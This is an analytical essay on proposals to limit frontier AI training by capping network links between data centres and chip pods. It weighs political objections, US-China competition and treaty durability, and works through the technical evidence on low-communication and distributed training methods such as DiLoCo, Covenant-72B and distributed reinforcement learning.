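Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes the broadest objection. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), he rejects "AI" as a useful name for something to govern. He argues that what people call AI is a combination of computing devices, networks, data and software, and that it progressed because all four improved. Because the same components serve every other use of computing, he sees no clear line between AI and the rest. Governing AI would therefore require controlling chip production, the internet, cloud companies, data and software together. Mueller worries that this would harm free expression, competition and experimentation, and warns that some proposals would centralise power so much that they could backfire on their proponents.

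Mueller applies this to a moratorium on AI development in a later article, which his research group, the Internet Governance Project, quotes in its post *anthropic tries to revive the ai pause* (2026). He argues that every government and every firm in the computer industry would have to comply, although each would have military or commercial reasons to defect, and that the governments that complied could not force a powerful one to stop. A moratorium that did work would involve "systematic surveillance and control of ICT capabilities worldwide" (ICT is information and communications technology).

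But a rule can restrict what a system does by regulating one of its components. A cap on the links between pods, which are large groups of AI chips, does not affect phones, home internet connections or ordinary servers. The reporting rule in Executive Order 14110 was even narrower, covering only very large clusters. Ansari considers the order proof that a government can administer reporting rules based on computing power, although nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if companies tried to cheat.

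Training also looks different from other computing, at least when the operator cooperates. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using signs such as power use and network traffic, though nobody has systematically tried to evade them.

Mueller's argument is much stronger against attempts to stop small or hidden runs. Slowing everyone's internet connection to hinder undeclared sites, which Rahman rejects, would be the kind of general control Mueller predicts. MIRI's draft treaty also extends to software by restricting research, and its rules for chips would have to tighten as training methods improve. The objection is therefore weak against a temporary limit on large declared data centres, but becomes stronger the longer the limit has to last. An international agreement would not address this objection, because it would extend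 the same controls to more countries.

### Who could still train a large model

Kryś and colleagues focus mostly on the risks of decentralised training, but they accept that it could reduce harmful concentrations of power. They add that it could give developers access to more data, because participants could contribute to a training run without giving up their privacy.

People who build decentralised training systems make the argument more forcefully. Toth and Oprisa (2026) write in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* that "whoever controls the largest clusters controls the frontier". Their company, Spheroid Labs, wants many small contributors, including owners of consumer GPUs, to be able to train a model together. They argue that independent projects will otherwise depend on scarce capital and on infrastructure that a few large companies control.

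The same reasoning applies to universities and smaller countries. Suppose that 50 universities have 1,000 H100s each. In 100 days at 40% utilisation, each could perform about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP alone, and together they could perform up to 1.7 × 10^26, minus the losses from working at a distance. A company with 500,000 H100s on one campus could perform 1.7 × 10^27. A law that only cut the links between sites would not affect the company's run, but would widen its advantage over the universities from a factor of 10 to a factor of 500.

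A cap between pods avoids this result, because a pod of 128 H100s has the same computing power whoever owns it. But it has a different drawback for newcomers, who could not train competitors to the models that the leading companies already have and could keep selling access to. It is unclear whether this is worse for newcomers than having no rule, since without one the leaders would also keep training.

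So far, linking data centres has mainly helped the largest companies, because training runs over the ordinary internet are still tiny compared with theirs. Toth and Oprisa's results are at an early stage. Their method divides a model into blocks and gives each block its own training objective, so a contributor needs to hold only one block and never waits for gradients from the others. On a standard collection of Wikipedia text, their best model reached a prediction error of 1.359, compared with about 1.32 for the same kind of model trained in the usual way.

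That model had 12 layers with a width of 512. By the usual estimate of 12 × width² parameters per layer, this comes to

12 × 12 × 512² ≈ 38 million parameters,

less than a ten-thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's. The best result came from a single-machine experiment, and a run over the public internet reached only 1.811. In a simulation of slow connections, quality matched that of perfectly synchronised training when 86% of updates arrived in time, but the run took almost five times as long. These experiments show that the method can learn. They say little about whether small contributors could train a model that competes with the leaders.

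The harm to such projects depends on the form of the rule. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a volunteer project with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to move its chips into a declared facility. That would end decentralised training except on a very small scale. A cap that applied only inside large data centres would not affect volunteers, but it would also not block the method that Rahman describes for secret runs.

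Another version of the objection is about governments. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the AI Futures Project's Plan A because its inspection equipment could let governments read most of what people ask AI systems. Enforcing a cap on links between data centres requires measuring only traffic volumes, so the objection applies less to a cap than to Plan A. One commenter on the essay argues more generally that any plan to restrain AI has a similar version that gives its enforcers more power, and that the enforcers would prefer that version.

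The AI Futures Project replies that it designed Plan A so that more companies in more countries would have leading models, and so that the public could see how developers train them. It accepts that the United States and China could start with Plan A and then switch to a more authoritarian version, but says the alternatives carry the same risk. An international agreement would not remove this risk and could make it worse, because two governments would decide who may train what.

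### What a country would lose by acting alone

As of late 2026, the US government opposes restrictions of this kind. At a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* quotes him as saying "robust" rather than "globalist". In both reports, he rejected anything that would "control and stifle" the technology.

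Trump sees leadership in AI as a contest with China and wants as little regulation as possible in order to win it, according to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026). His administration also considers a global pause unacceptable and prefers partnerships with individual countries to multilateral decisions, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

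Congress might take a different view after the Democratic victory in the November 2026 midterms. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* mentions a bill, introduced in June, to pause construction of new data centres until Congress passes safeguards. The bill has not become law, and a pause on construction would not affect the links between existing sites.

China is building a national network to join its data centres. By June 2026 it had more than 70 "computing power transmission corridors" between computing hubs and major regions, and had approved 17 regional nodes for interconnection, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). The state news agency puts the country's AI computing capacity at 2,185 × 10^18 operations per second, 177% more than a year earlier. If that figure refers to 16-bit precision,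 which Xinhua does not specify, it equals about 2.2 million H100s, less than the 3 million H100-equivalents estimated for Google alone in late 2025.

Estimates of the cost of China's national computing network differ. Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) reports that a spokesperson for China's planning agency expects 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new investment between 2026 and 2030, mainly from companies. An earlier Bloomberg report, relayed in Interfax's *КНР за пять лет вложит $295 млрд в строительство национальной сети дата-центров*, described a draft plan for 2 trillion yuan over five years, financed mostly by government debt. Under that plan, state companies such as China Mobile would run most of the data centres, and the network would include private companies' scattered sites by 2028. The smaller figure excludes spending by private companies such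 as Alibaba and Tencent, which may explain part of the difference. Bloomberg's sources said the details could change.

Xinhua lists film rendering, autonomous driving and finance among the network's uses, along with training large models, and emphasises moving work to regions with cheap wind and solar power, such as Inner Mongolia. Signals between Inner Mongolia and Beijing take no more than 5 milliseconds, far less than the 24 milliseconds in Epoch AI's design for a training run across 23 sites. Xinhua does not give the capacity of the links or describe any model trained across several hubs, so the network is evidence only that China may soon be able to train models this way. Opponents can still fairly point out that an American isolation requirement would forbid the kind of network that China has made a national priority.

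The best reply comes from ChinaTalk, which expects the United States to keep its lead under moderate limits. Chinese developers train partly on the outputs of American models and adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work, so they will have less to copy if those companies slow down. Each improvement also takes several times as much computing power as the last, so giving up a large share of its chips sets a company back less than one might expect.

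However, a strict isolation requirement that confined training to single pods would not be moderate. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 with more than seven times the computation that a pod of 128 H100s could supply in 100 days. If American companies had to train within single pods while Chinese companies did not, an American lead of six or seven months might last somewhat longer than usual, but it would not last for years. A rule that only cut the links between sites would burden the United States much less, but it would also prevent much less.

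Investment might also move abroad. US stocks fell sharply after the midterms, and NDTV reports that investors feared closer scrutiny of data centres. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, lost 9.8% in a day. These falls are evidence that investors expect losses, but they don't show where companies would build instead. American companies do have options abroad. Chatham House mentions data centres in Norway and the United Arab Emirates that the US government and OpenAI support. A law that applied only to sites in the United States would give companies a reason to run their largest training jobs in other countries.

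The government could close this gap by applying the duty to American companies and chips wherever they are. It already regulates some computing abroad. Days before Trump's speech in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips remotely through data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. ChinaTalk expects that revenue lost by American developers would not necessarily go to Chinese ones.

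An agreement binding both countries would remove most of the disadvantage, although companies could still move to a third country outside it. There is little sign of such an agreement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026), the November talks were to cover safety protocols, standards for testing models and an emergency channel, and earlier rounds had produced little of substance.

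### Whether an agreement would last

Even a signed agreement could fail. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that monitoring can reveal whether a country has broken its obligations but cannot give it a reason to keep accepting them as technology, leaders and relative power change. He thinks supporters of Plan A mistake a shared fear of catastrophe for a bargain both sides would want to keep. Plan A would attract China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the terms the United States would find hardest to accept. China would see an agreement that preserved the American lead as containment.

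Link limits would raise the same dispute. A ban only on links between sites would favour the United States, which has very large campuses, over China, which plans to join scattered ones. A cap on links between pods would affect the two countries more evenly, but the country in the lead would give up more by accepting it.

The Internet Governance Project reached a similar view after promoting a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks. It found that everyone knew what such a body would have to do, and that the difficulty was getting rival states to commit to it.

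The strongest answer is that monitoring can remove suspicion, which is itself a reason to leave an agreement. A government that still fears uncontrolled AI is more likely to keep its promise if it can see that its rival is doing the same. Friedman's argument shows that monitoring is not enough, because that fear must also persist. The AI Futures Project adds that the country falling behind has the most to gain from a deal, so one side should usually want it. But the leading country would still need persuading, and *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* expresses doubt that China, which leads in many other industries, will see itself as the one in danger.

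The essay also objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disagreements. In the plan's example, a Chinese company discovers a way for models to keep learning while in use, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents threaten each other until they reach a compromise. The AI Futures Project replies that the arrangement would still be better than no agreement, and says it would welcome a better procedure. A numerical cap needs fewer case-by-case decisions, but the two governments would still have to agree on each revision. If they could not, the old cap would gradually become too loose to stop training or too tight for ordinary services.

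Friedman would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse. Link limits at declared civilian sites fit that description fairly well, though they suit a short agreement better because they are easy to undo. Plan A estimates a roughly 48% chance that its agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the yearly risk were constant, that would be about 6% a year, or 12% over two years. Both numbers rest on the authors' guess and assume that the countries have already signed, and individual authors give Plan A only a 3 to 15% chance of happening.

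A domestic law would not require rivals to reach an agreement, but a new government could reverse it. Executive Order 14110 lasted less than 15 months before a new president revoked it. An act of Congress would be harder to undo, but also harder to pass.

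## How much communication large training runs need

A cap on the speed of links between data centres would stop large pretraining runs only if those runs need fast links. Ordinary training clearly needs them, but there is dispute about low-communication training. By 2023, developers had tried it on models of at most 400 million parameters, and in 2026 they used it to train one with 72.7 billion.

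### How DiLoCo works

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced the best-known method at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The name is short for "distributed low-communication". Each group of chips, called a worker, has a full copy of the model and its own share of the training data. The workers then repeat a cycle:

1. Each worker trains its copy alone for H steps, typically several hundred, using a standard training algorithm. Nothing passes between workers during this time.
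2. Each worker subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with. The difference contains one number per parameter and sums up what the copy learned in those H steps.
3. The workers exchange these differences and average them.
4. A second algorithm, the outer optimiser, treats the average as if it were a gradient and uses it to update the weights that all the workers started from. Every worker loads the result, and the cycle begins again.

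With k workers, shared starting weights θ, and weights θ_i on worker i after H steps, the average difference and the update are

Δ = (1/k) × Σ (θ − θ_i)

θ_new = OuterOpt(θ, Δ).

If the outer optimiser just subtracted Δ, the new weights would be the plain average of the workers' models. Douillard and colleagues got much better results with momentum, which makes each update continue partly in the direction of earlier ones. Each exchange carries as much data as an ordinary gradient exchange but happens only once every H steps, so total traffic falls by a factor of H.

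The main experiment used a model with 150 million parameters. After 24,000 ordinary training steps, eight workers trained it for 64,000 more and exchanged updates every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower means better text prediction), compared with 15.30 for ordinary data-parallel training with the same data and computing power. Perplexity was only 2.9% higher when workers exchanged updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50.

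Adding workers helped much less. Going from 8 workers to 64 used eight times as much computing power but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96, and 16 workers did slightly better than 64. Ordinary training also gains little from larger and larger batches, so the small improvement is not entirely due to DiLoCo. But someone who wanted to evade a cap between pods would need far more than eight workers.

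### What later versions changed

In the original DiLoCo method, the link between workers is idle for hundreds of steps and then has to carry the whole model while they wait. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) divided the model into fragments and sent these at different times, let the workers keep training while a fragment was in transit, and reduced each number sent to four bits.

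The Streaming DiLoCo paper simulated how fast a link would have to be for the chips to spend 95% of their time computing. Streaming DiLoCo needed 1 to 5 gigabits per second for models of 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, while ordinary data-parallel training needed 100, 200 and 300 gigabits per second respectively. The required speed grows much more slowly than the model because a larger model also takes longer to compute each step. The models trained in the paper's real experiments had at most 4 billion parameters, used two workers, and were about as good as models trained the ordinary way.

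The changes seem to depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model in which workers kept training during an exchange, but without the fragments or the compression. Training broke down within about 900 steps. The overlap also saved almost no time on slow links, because Streaming DiLoCo can overlap only about five steps before quality suffers.

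Google researchers also studied how DiLoCo's quality losses change with scale, in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025). Epoch AI interprets the results as showing that going from one worker to eight reduces quality as much as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 workers would need about six times as much compute as a single site to reach the same quality. Rahman uses a more favourable trend from the same study, in which the quality loss shrinks as models get larger.

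SparseLoCo, introduced in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), compresses updates much further. Each worker sends only the most important changes, at low precision. It stores what it leaves out and adds it to later updates, so small changes are delayed rather than lost.

The newest version of DiLoCo addresses hardware failures. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, according to *Agora* (2026), a paper on pretraining over the internet. In ordinary training and in earlier forms of DiLoCo, one failed chip can hold up all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), also from Google, describes a method that lets workers keep training without waiting for one another. A central program collects fragments from whichever workers are ready, gives more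 weight to workers that have processed more data, and sends back the combined result.

With eight workers, a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training. The system needed about a hundredth as much bandwidth as ordinary training. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, it did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could continue on the surviving chips.

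Google DeepMind (2026) also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. That is slow for a data centre but at least 2,000 times Scher and Thiergart's cap of 1 megabit per second. The work shows that leading companies have reasons to develop these methods even if no government limits links, because a company with a million chips would want a training run to continue despite constant failures.

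| Method | Largest model trained | Workers | Reduction in traffic or bandwidth | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 0.4 billion | 8 | 500-fold | Slightly better than data-parallel training with the same compute |
| Streaming DiLoCo | 4 billion | 2 | About 100-fold | Similar to data-parallel training |
| SparseLoCo, as used for Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | Up to 20 | About 4,400-fold | Similar to other developers' models of that size |
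| Decoupled DiLoCo | 12 billion | 8 in the main tests | About 100-fold | Within 0.3 points on text for the 5-billion model |

(The SparseLoCo figure multiplies 30 local steps by 146-fold compression.)

### When a link slows training down

A link does not delay low-communication training if the workers take at least as long to train between exchanges as an exchange takes to complete:

H × t ≥ (U / c) / B.

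Here H is the number of local steps, t the time per step, U the size of an update, c the compression factor and B the bandwidth. A model with 100 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, has updates of 200 gigabytes. At 400 gigabits per second, the usual speed inside a data centre, sending one takes

200 gigabytes / 50 gigabytes per second = 4 seconds.

Sending 200 gigabytes at 1 megabyte per second, Sarbakysh and Moskvin's hard limit, takes 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days. Rahman's default of 150-fold compression reduces this to about 1,330 seconds, or 22 minutes.

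The number of local steps this requires depends on how long each step takes. In ten seconds, a pod of 128 H100s can train a model of this size on about 850,000 tokens, which is a plausible share of a batch. The last column below assumes ten-second steps and 150-fold compression.

| Link | Time to send 200 gigabytes | With 150-fold compression | Local steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabits/s, inside a data centre | 4 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 1 |
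| 1 gigabit/s, Lucid Computing's cap | 27 minutes | 11 seconds | 2 |
| 100 megabits/s, household internet | 4.4 hours | 1.8 minutes | 11 |
| 1 megabyte/s, Sarbakysh and Moskvin's hard limit | 2.3 days | 22 minutes | 134 |
| 1 megabit/s, Scher and Thiergart's cap | 18.5 days | 3 hours | 1,067 |

Without compression, a link of 1 megabyte per second would require 20,000 local steps between synchronisations, ten times the longest interval in the original DiLoCo experiments. With compression, it would require 134, which is well within the tested range. Scher and Thiergart's cap would require slightly more than the 1,000 steps that did little harm to a small model in 2023.

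However, no run described here has combined so many local steps with so much compression. Training under the tightest cap in the table would require a total reduction in communication of about 160,000-fold, some 36 times what Covenant-72B achieved. Scher and Thiergart's assumption of a 10,000-fold reduction looked speculative in 2024, but Covenant-72B has since come within about a factor of two of that figure, so the hundredfold safety margin in their cap now seems necessary.

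The condition shows only whether the chips have to wait. A run can satisfy it and still produce a worse model, because of the losses that Rahman's efficiency factors estimate.

It also assumes that each worker can hold the whole model. Training takes much more memory than inference, since the chips also store gradients and the training algorithm's running averages. Lucid Computing puts the total at 8 to 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs 0.8 to 1.6 terabytes. A pod of 128 H100s has 10 terabytes, which is easily enough for that model but not for one with several trillion parameters.

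Compression factors can also mislead, because they depend on the starting format. Epoch AI measures savings relative to 32-bit numbers. If Covenant-72B's factor of 146 uses the same baseline, the compression shrinks a 16-bit update only about 73-fold, and the 22 minutes in the example become roughly 45.

Finally, the condition assumes that the link is always busy and carries no other traffic. If each fragment may spend only about five steps in transit, a developer would have to divide the model into at least 27 fragments to keep the link busy over an interval of 134 steps. Users' requests would also take up part of a capped link. Every worker has to both send and receive updates, which matters on household connections with slow uploads.

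### The largest runs so far

The 2024 INTELLECT-1 run used DiLoCo to train a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, a total of about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Participants trained locally for 100 steps, which took 38 minutes, then waited 7 minutes while they exchanged 8-bit updates, so their chips were computing 84% of the time.

The method reduced quality modestly, judging by a comparison of models trained with similar amounts of compute. Epoch AI compares INTELLECT-1 with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model that took a similar amount of compute, and finds them about equally capable. Kryś and colleagues note that early models of this kind do worse on tests than other models of similar size, but comparing by compute is fairer because a small model trained on a lot of text can match a larger one trained on less.

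*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a training run over ordinary internet connections. Anyone could join or leave without permission, and a scheme checked and rewarded each participant's updates. Up to 20 participants trained at a time, each with a full copy of the model. The run took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, just under half the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit a run. This amount of compute implies about 1.1 trillion training tokens. Rahman reports that the chips spent 94.5% of their time computing.

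The developers call the model "broadly competitive" with centrally trained models of similar size. According to Rahman, it matched Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, with substantially fewer training tokens. This is good evidence that the method works at that scale, but improvements in training data and techniques since 2023 could hide a considerable loss in performance from slow links. A clean comparison would require training the same model on the same data at one site.

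Covenant-72B is the largest published run based on DiLoCo, but perhaps not the largest decentralised run by compute. Epoch AI's review of December 2025 also lists Protocol Model 8B, from the start-up Pluralis Research, and Consilience 40B, from Nous Research. The review gives a range for the compute of the largest runs, with an upper end of 6 × 10^23 FLOP. All of these runs are small compared with those of the leading companies.

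| Training run | FLOP | Compared with Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10^22 | An eighth |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 7 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 80 times |
| GPT-5 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 6.6 × 10^25 | 140 times |
| Grok 4 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 5 × 10^26 | 1,000 times |

Epoch AI expects decentralised training runs to gain on leading companies' runs but not to catch up this decade. The compute used in the largest decentralised runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while that of leading companies' runs has recently grown 5-fold a year. If both rates continued, decentralised runs would catch up around the middle of 2031.

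Epoch AI doubts that the growth can last that long, mainly because volunteers and start-ups would struggle to gather enough chips. Templar, the network behind Covenant-72B, had about a three-hundredth of the computing power of a leading data centre at the time of the review. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project in history, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly as much as it took to train GPT-4. A network with as much investment as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion, could reach 3 × 10^27 FLOP. From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised networks could grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold. It does not expect bandwidth to be the limit soon.

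The forecast is somewhat reassuring for a government worried about distributed training by volunteers. It has little bearing on a large company whose data centres are subject to a cap on communication between pods, because that company already has the chips.

Suppose the company wants to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days. Without efficiency losses, it would need about 230 pods of 128 H100s. Under Epoch AI's rule of a 1.5-fold loss for every eightfold increase in workers, it would need about 850 pods, less than four times as many. That is around 109,000 chips, which fit on one large campus. The rule comes from experiments with few workers, so the true loss could be much larger, but it would have to be far above this estimate to produce the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart want.

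On present evidence, a very strict cap would still obstruct a training run across the company's 850 pods, while a loose one would not. By the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, an efficient run of this size would train a model with about 0.9 trillion parameters. After 150-fold compression, each update would be 12 gigabytes. Under Lucid Computing's cap, sending an update would take about a minute and a half, so ten local steps between updates would be enough. Under Scher and Thiergart's cap, it would take almost 27 hours, or about 9,600 steps, far more than in any of these experiments. The company could train a smaller model for longer, but would get less from its compute.

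### Lucid Computing's estimate

This seems to contradict Lucid Computing's estimate that its design would multiply the chips or time needed by at least 350. The company is developing the system it evaluates, so it has a commercial interest in a high number. But outsiders can check the calculation, because the AI-generated appendix that contains it gives the formula and lists several weaknesses.

The main assumption is that the developer wants a model with 60 trillion parameters. At 8 bytes per parameter, training it requires 480 terabytes of memory, while one rack of 72 GB200 chips has 30.5 terabytes, including slower memory. Each copy of the model therefore has to span at least 16 racks. DiLoCo does not reduce the traffic between the racks that hold one copy, because it only reduces traffic between copies.

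The racks would have to use pipeline parallelism. For every token, activations cross 15 boundaries on the way forward and gradients cross 15 on the way back. Each crossing involves about 32 kilobytes, or 8 after fourfold compression. The random router that is part of the design makes this worse. Only one rack in 16 holds the layers that a given message is meant for, so a message needs 16 attempts on average. Without any limits a rack would process 12,000 tokens per second, and the cap is 125 megabytes per second:

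12,000 × 30 × 8,192 bytes × 16 / (125 × 10^6 bytes) ≈ 380.

Lucid Computing gives about 370 and rounds down to 350. The result varies a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Multiplier, by Lucid Computing's figures |
|---|---|
| Fast memory only, so 36 racks per copy; no compression | 7,800 |
| All memory, so 16 racks per copy; no compression | 1,500 |
| 16 racks per copy, fourfold compression | 370 |
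| Eightfold compression and an unusually narrow model | 140 |
| Operator chooses which racks each router serves; no compression | 90–220 |
| Operator chooses which racks each router serves; with compression | 25 |

The last two rows matter most in practice. If operators can put all the racks that hold the same layers behind one router, random delivery no longer hinders them. Lucid Computing therefore wants auditors to control the assignment and reshuffle it regularly, so the estimate depends as much on good inspection as on the cap.

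Compression is another weak point. Lucid Computing treats eightfold compression of activations as unproven for a leading model, but Epoch AI reports that Pluralis has compressed them up to 100-fold while training an 8-billion-parameter model. If that worked at 60 trillion parameters, the 1,500 in the second row would fall to about 15. That model would be 7,500 times as large as the one Pluralis trained, so this possibility is worth watching but does not refute the figure in the table.

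Methods that avoid using a full copy of the model could also undermine the estimate. Toth and Oprisa's block-by-block training is one attempt, but the evidence for it comes mainly from very small models.

The estimate does not hold for models that fit on one rack. At 8 bytes per parameter, a rack's fast memory can hold the data structures needed to train a model of about 1.7 trillion parameters, two and a half times the size of DeepSeek-V3. No activations need to leave the rack. After 150-fold compression, an update is about 23 gigabytes and takes three minutes to send under the cap, as long as 18 ten-second training steps. The random router hardly hinders this, because every rack needs the same averaged update, so an update is useful wherever the router sends it.

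Lucid Computing says its cap and router "still deny such runs any efficient multi-pod scale-out". By the arithmetic above, that is probably wrong. At 20 tokens per parameter, training a 1.7-trillion-parameter model would take about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, 70% of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The appendix also underrates low-communication training by giving 10 billion parameters as the size of the largest public runs of this kind, which Covenant-72B has since exceeded.

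The estimate of 350 applies only to models much too large for one pod, so it does not really conflict with the success of DiLoCo. In effect, a loose cap limits the size of models more than the computing power used to train them. Smaller pods would lower that size limit.

### What would settle the dispute

The most useful experiment would vary the number of copies of the model trained in parallel. Researchers could train the same model on the same data with 1, 8, 64 and 512 copies, keep the total compute constant, and compare the results. They could run the whole test in a single data centre with fast connections, because the model's quality depends on how often the copies exchange updates and what the updates contain, not on where the chips are.

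It would also be fairly cheap. A model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 8,300 hours on one H100 at 40% utilisation. At $2 to $4 an hour, a range that Lucid Computing uses for illustration, each run would cost $17,000 to $33,000. The same test with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens would cost $1.7 million to $3.3 million per run. (At 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, each of those runs would slightly exceed the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, so governments would have to do this research before such a treaty took effect or write in an exception.)

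A second set of runs should combine long intervals between synchronisations with heavy compression. Runs so far include small models trained with 500 or more local steps per interval and no compression, and a large model trained with 30 steps and 146-fold compression. Training a model of at least 100 billion parameters with 1,000 steps and 150-fold compression would show whether Scher and Thiergart's cap still has a margin of safety.

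Kryś and colleagues raise the remaining question of whether savings like DiLoCo's are possible when several sites share one copy of a model. For pipelines, researchers could test this by training a model of at least 100 billion parameters with activations compressed 100-fold. If it learned as well as one trained without compression, even a strict limit on pod size would do much less to limit model size.

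## Whether the limits would reach reinforcement learning and small experiments

The estimates so far concern pretraining, which produces a base model. Developers then improve that model by other methods. They also test ideas in many small runs before starting a large one. Both activities need less communication between pods, so a cap that stops pretraining might hardly affect them.

### What reinforcement learning sends over the network

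Reinforcement learning for language models repeats a cycle:

1. Many copies of the model generate attempts at a set of tasks. Developers call these attempts rollouts.
2. A program scores each attempt, for instance by checking the answer to a maths problem or running tests on a piece of code.
3. A separate group of chips, the trainer, computes a gradient that makes high-scoring attempts more likely, and updates the weights.
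4. The trainer sends the new weights to the chips that generate attempts.

In pretraining, every forward pass comes with a backward pass. Kryś and colleagues say that reinforcement learning can easily involve 1,000 forward passes for each backward one. Counting passes exaggerates the difference in computation, because each forward pass during generation produces one token, while a backward pass covers whole texts. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which generating attempts took about 4.5 times as much computation as training on them, or 82% of the total.

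The network carries weights in one direction and scored text in the other, and the weights are far larger. INTELLECT-2's weights came to 62 gigabytes. Each cycle used 4,096 attempts, 16 for each of 256 tasks. If every attempt had run to 10,000 tokens, the longest target length in the main experiment, then at three bytes per token the text would have come to

4,096 × 10,000 × 3 bytes ≈ 120 megabytes,

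about a five-hundredth of the weights.

Only the trainer's chips exchange gradients, while the other chips do the same work as when they serve users. For example, Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, says in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) that it trained its model with the same tools that the finished product uses and had an inference provider, Fireworks AI, generate the attempts. Unless an inspector can check which model is running, the clearest sign of training visible at the edge of such a pod is that new weights keep arriving.

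### Systems that train across distant sites

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 from QwQ-32B, an openly released model with 32 billion parameters. The training ran on a central cluster while contributors around the world generated the attempts. Sending out new weights took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits per second. The chips kept working in the meantime because the trainer accepted attempts generated with weights two steps out of date. In a preliminary test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Jaghouar and colleagues found that a delay of four steps did no harm.

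The finished model was only slightly better than QwQ-32B. It scored 78.8 on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 76.6 for QwQ-32B, and 67.8 on a programming test, compared with 66.1, but it lost about two points on following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to the extensive reinforcement learning that QwQ-32B had already undergone. Kryś and colleagues cite a later comparison in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, though they consider it unclear whether decentralised training was the cause. The run is good evidence that the method works over ordinary connections, but it provides little evidence that the method produces a much better model.

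Later systems send far less data, because one step of reinforcement learning changes very few of the weights that the generating chips use. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) traces this to rounding. The trainer stores each weight in 32 bits, but the chips run the model with 16-bit copies, which cannot register a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight's size. A weight of 0.01 would have to move by about 4 × 10^-5 to change its 16-bit copy, but a typical step moves it by about 3 × 10^-6. The copy changes only after roughly a dozen steps in the same direction, so about 99% of the copies stay the same from one step to the next.

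The trainer can therefore send only the weights that changed, without losing any information. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced each update from 14 gigabytes to 140 megabytes. The link then needed about 0.2 gigabits per second, instead of 20, to keep the chips busy 90% of the time. Pretraining updates can't be reduced nearly as much, because the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, is about 100 times higher.

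In *AuroraRL*, Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) used the same property to train models of 4 to 14 billion parameters across up to four regions in North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific. Their system cut the weight traffic of an 8-billion-parameter model 79-fold and came within 9% of the speed of an ideal single data centre. They also found that only 1.85% of the weights changed per step in a 72-billion-parameter model, so the effect is not confined to small models. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes another lossless method, which cuts weight traffic about 100-fold. *ECHO-2* (2026) covers models of up to 32 billion parameters and lets the operator set how out of date the weights may be. Its rewards were comparable to those of strong baselines.

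Composer 2 is by far the largest published example. It has 1.04 trillion parameters, and Cursor trained all of them. Clusters in the United States and Europe generated the attempts. They had no direct connection to the training cluster, but downloaded each step's changes to the parameters from ordinary cloud storage. The compressed changes came to "a handful of gigabytes" per step. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* gives a higher figure for a model of similar size, an average of 20.3 gibibytes (about 22 gigabytes), or 1.98% of the full model.

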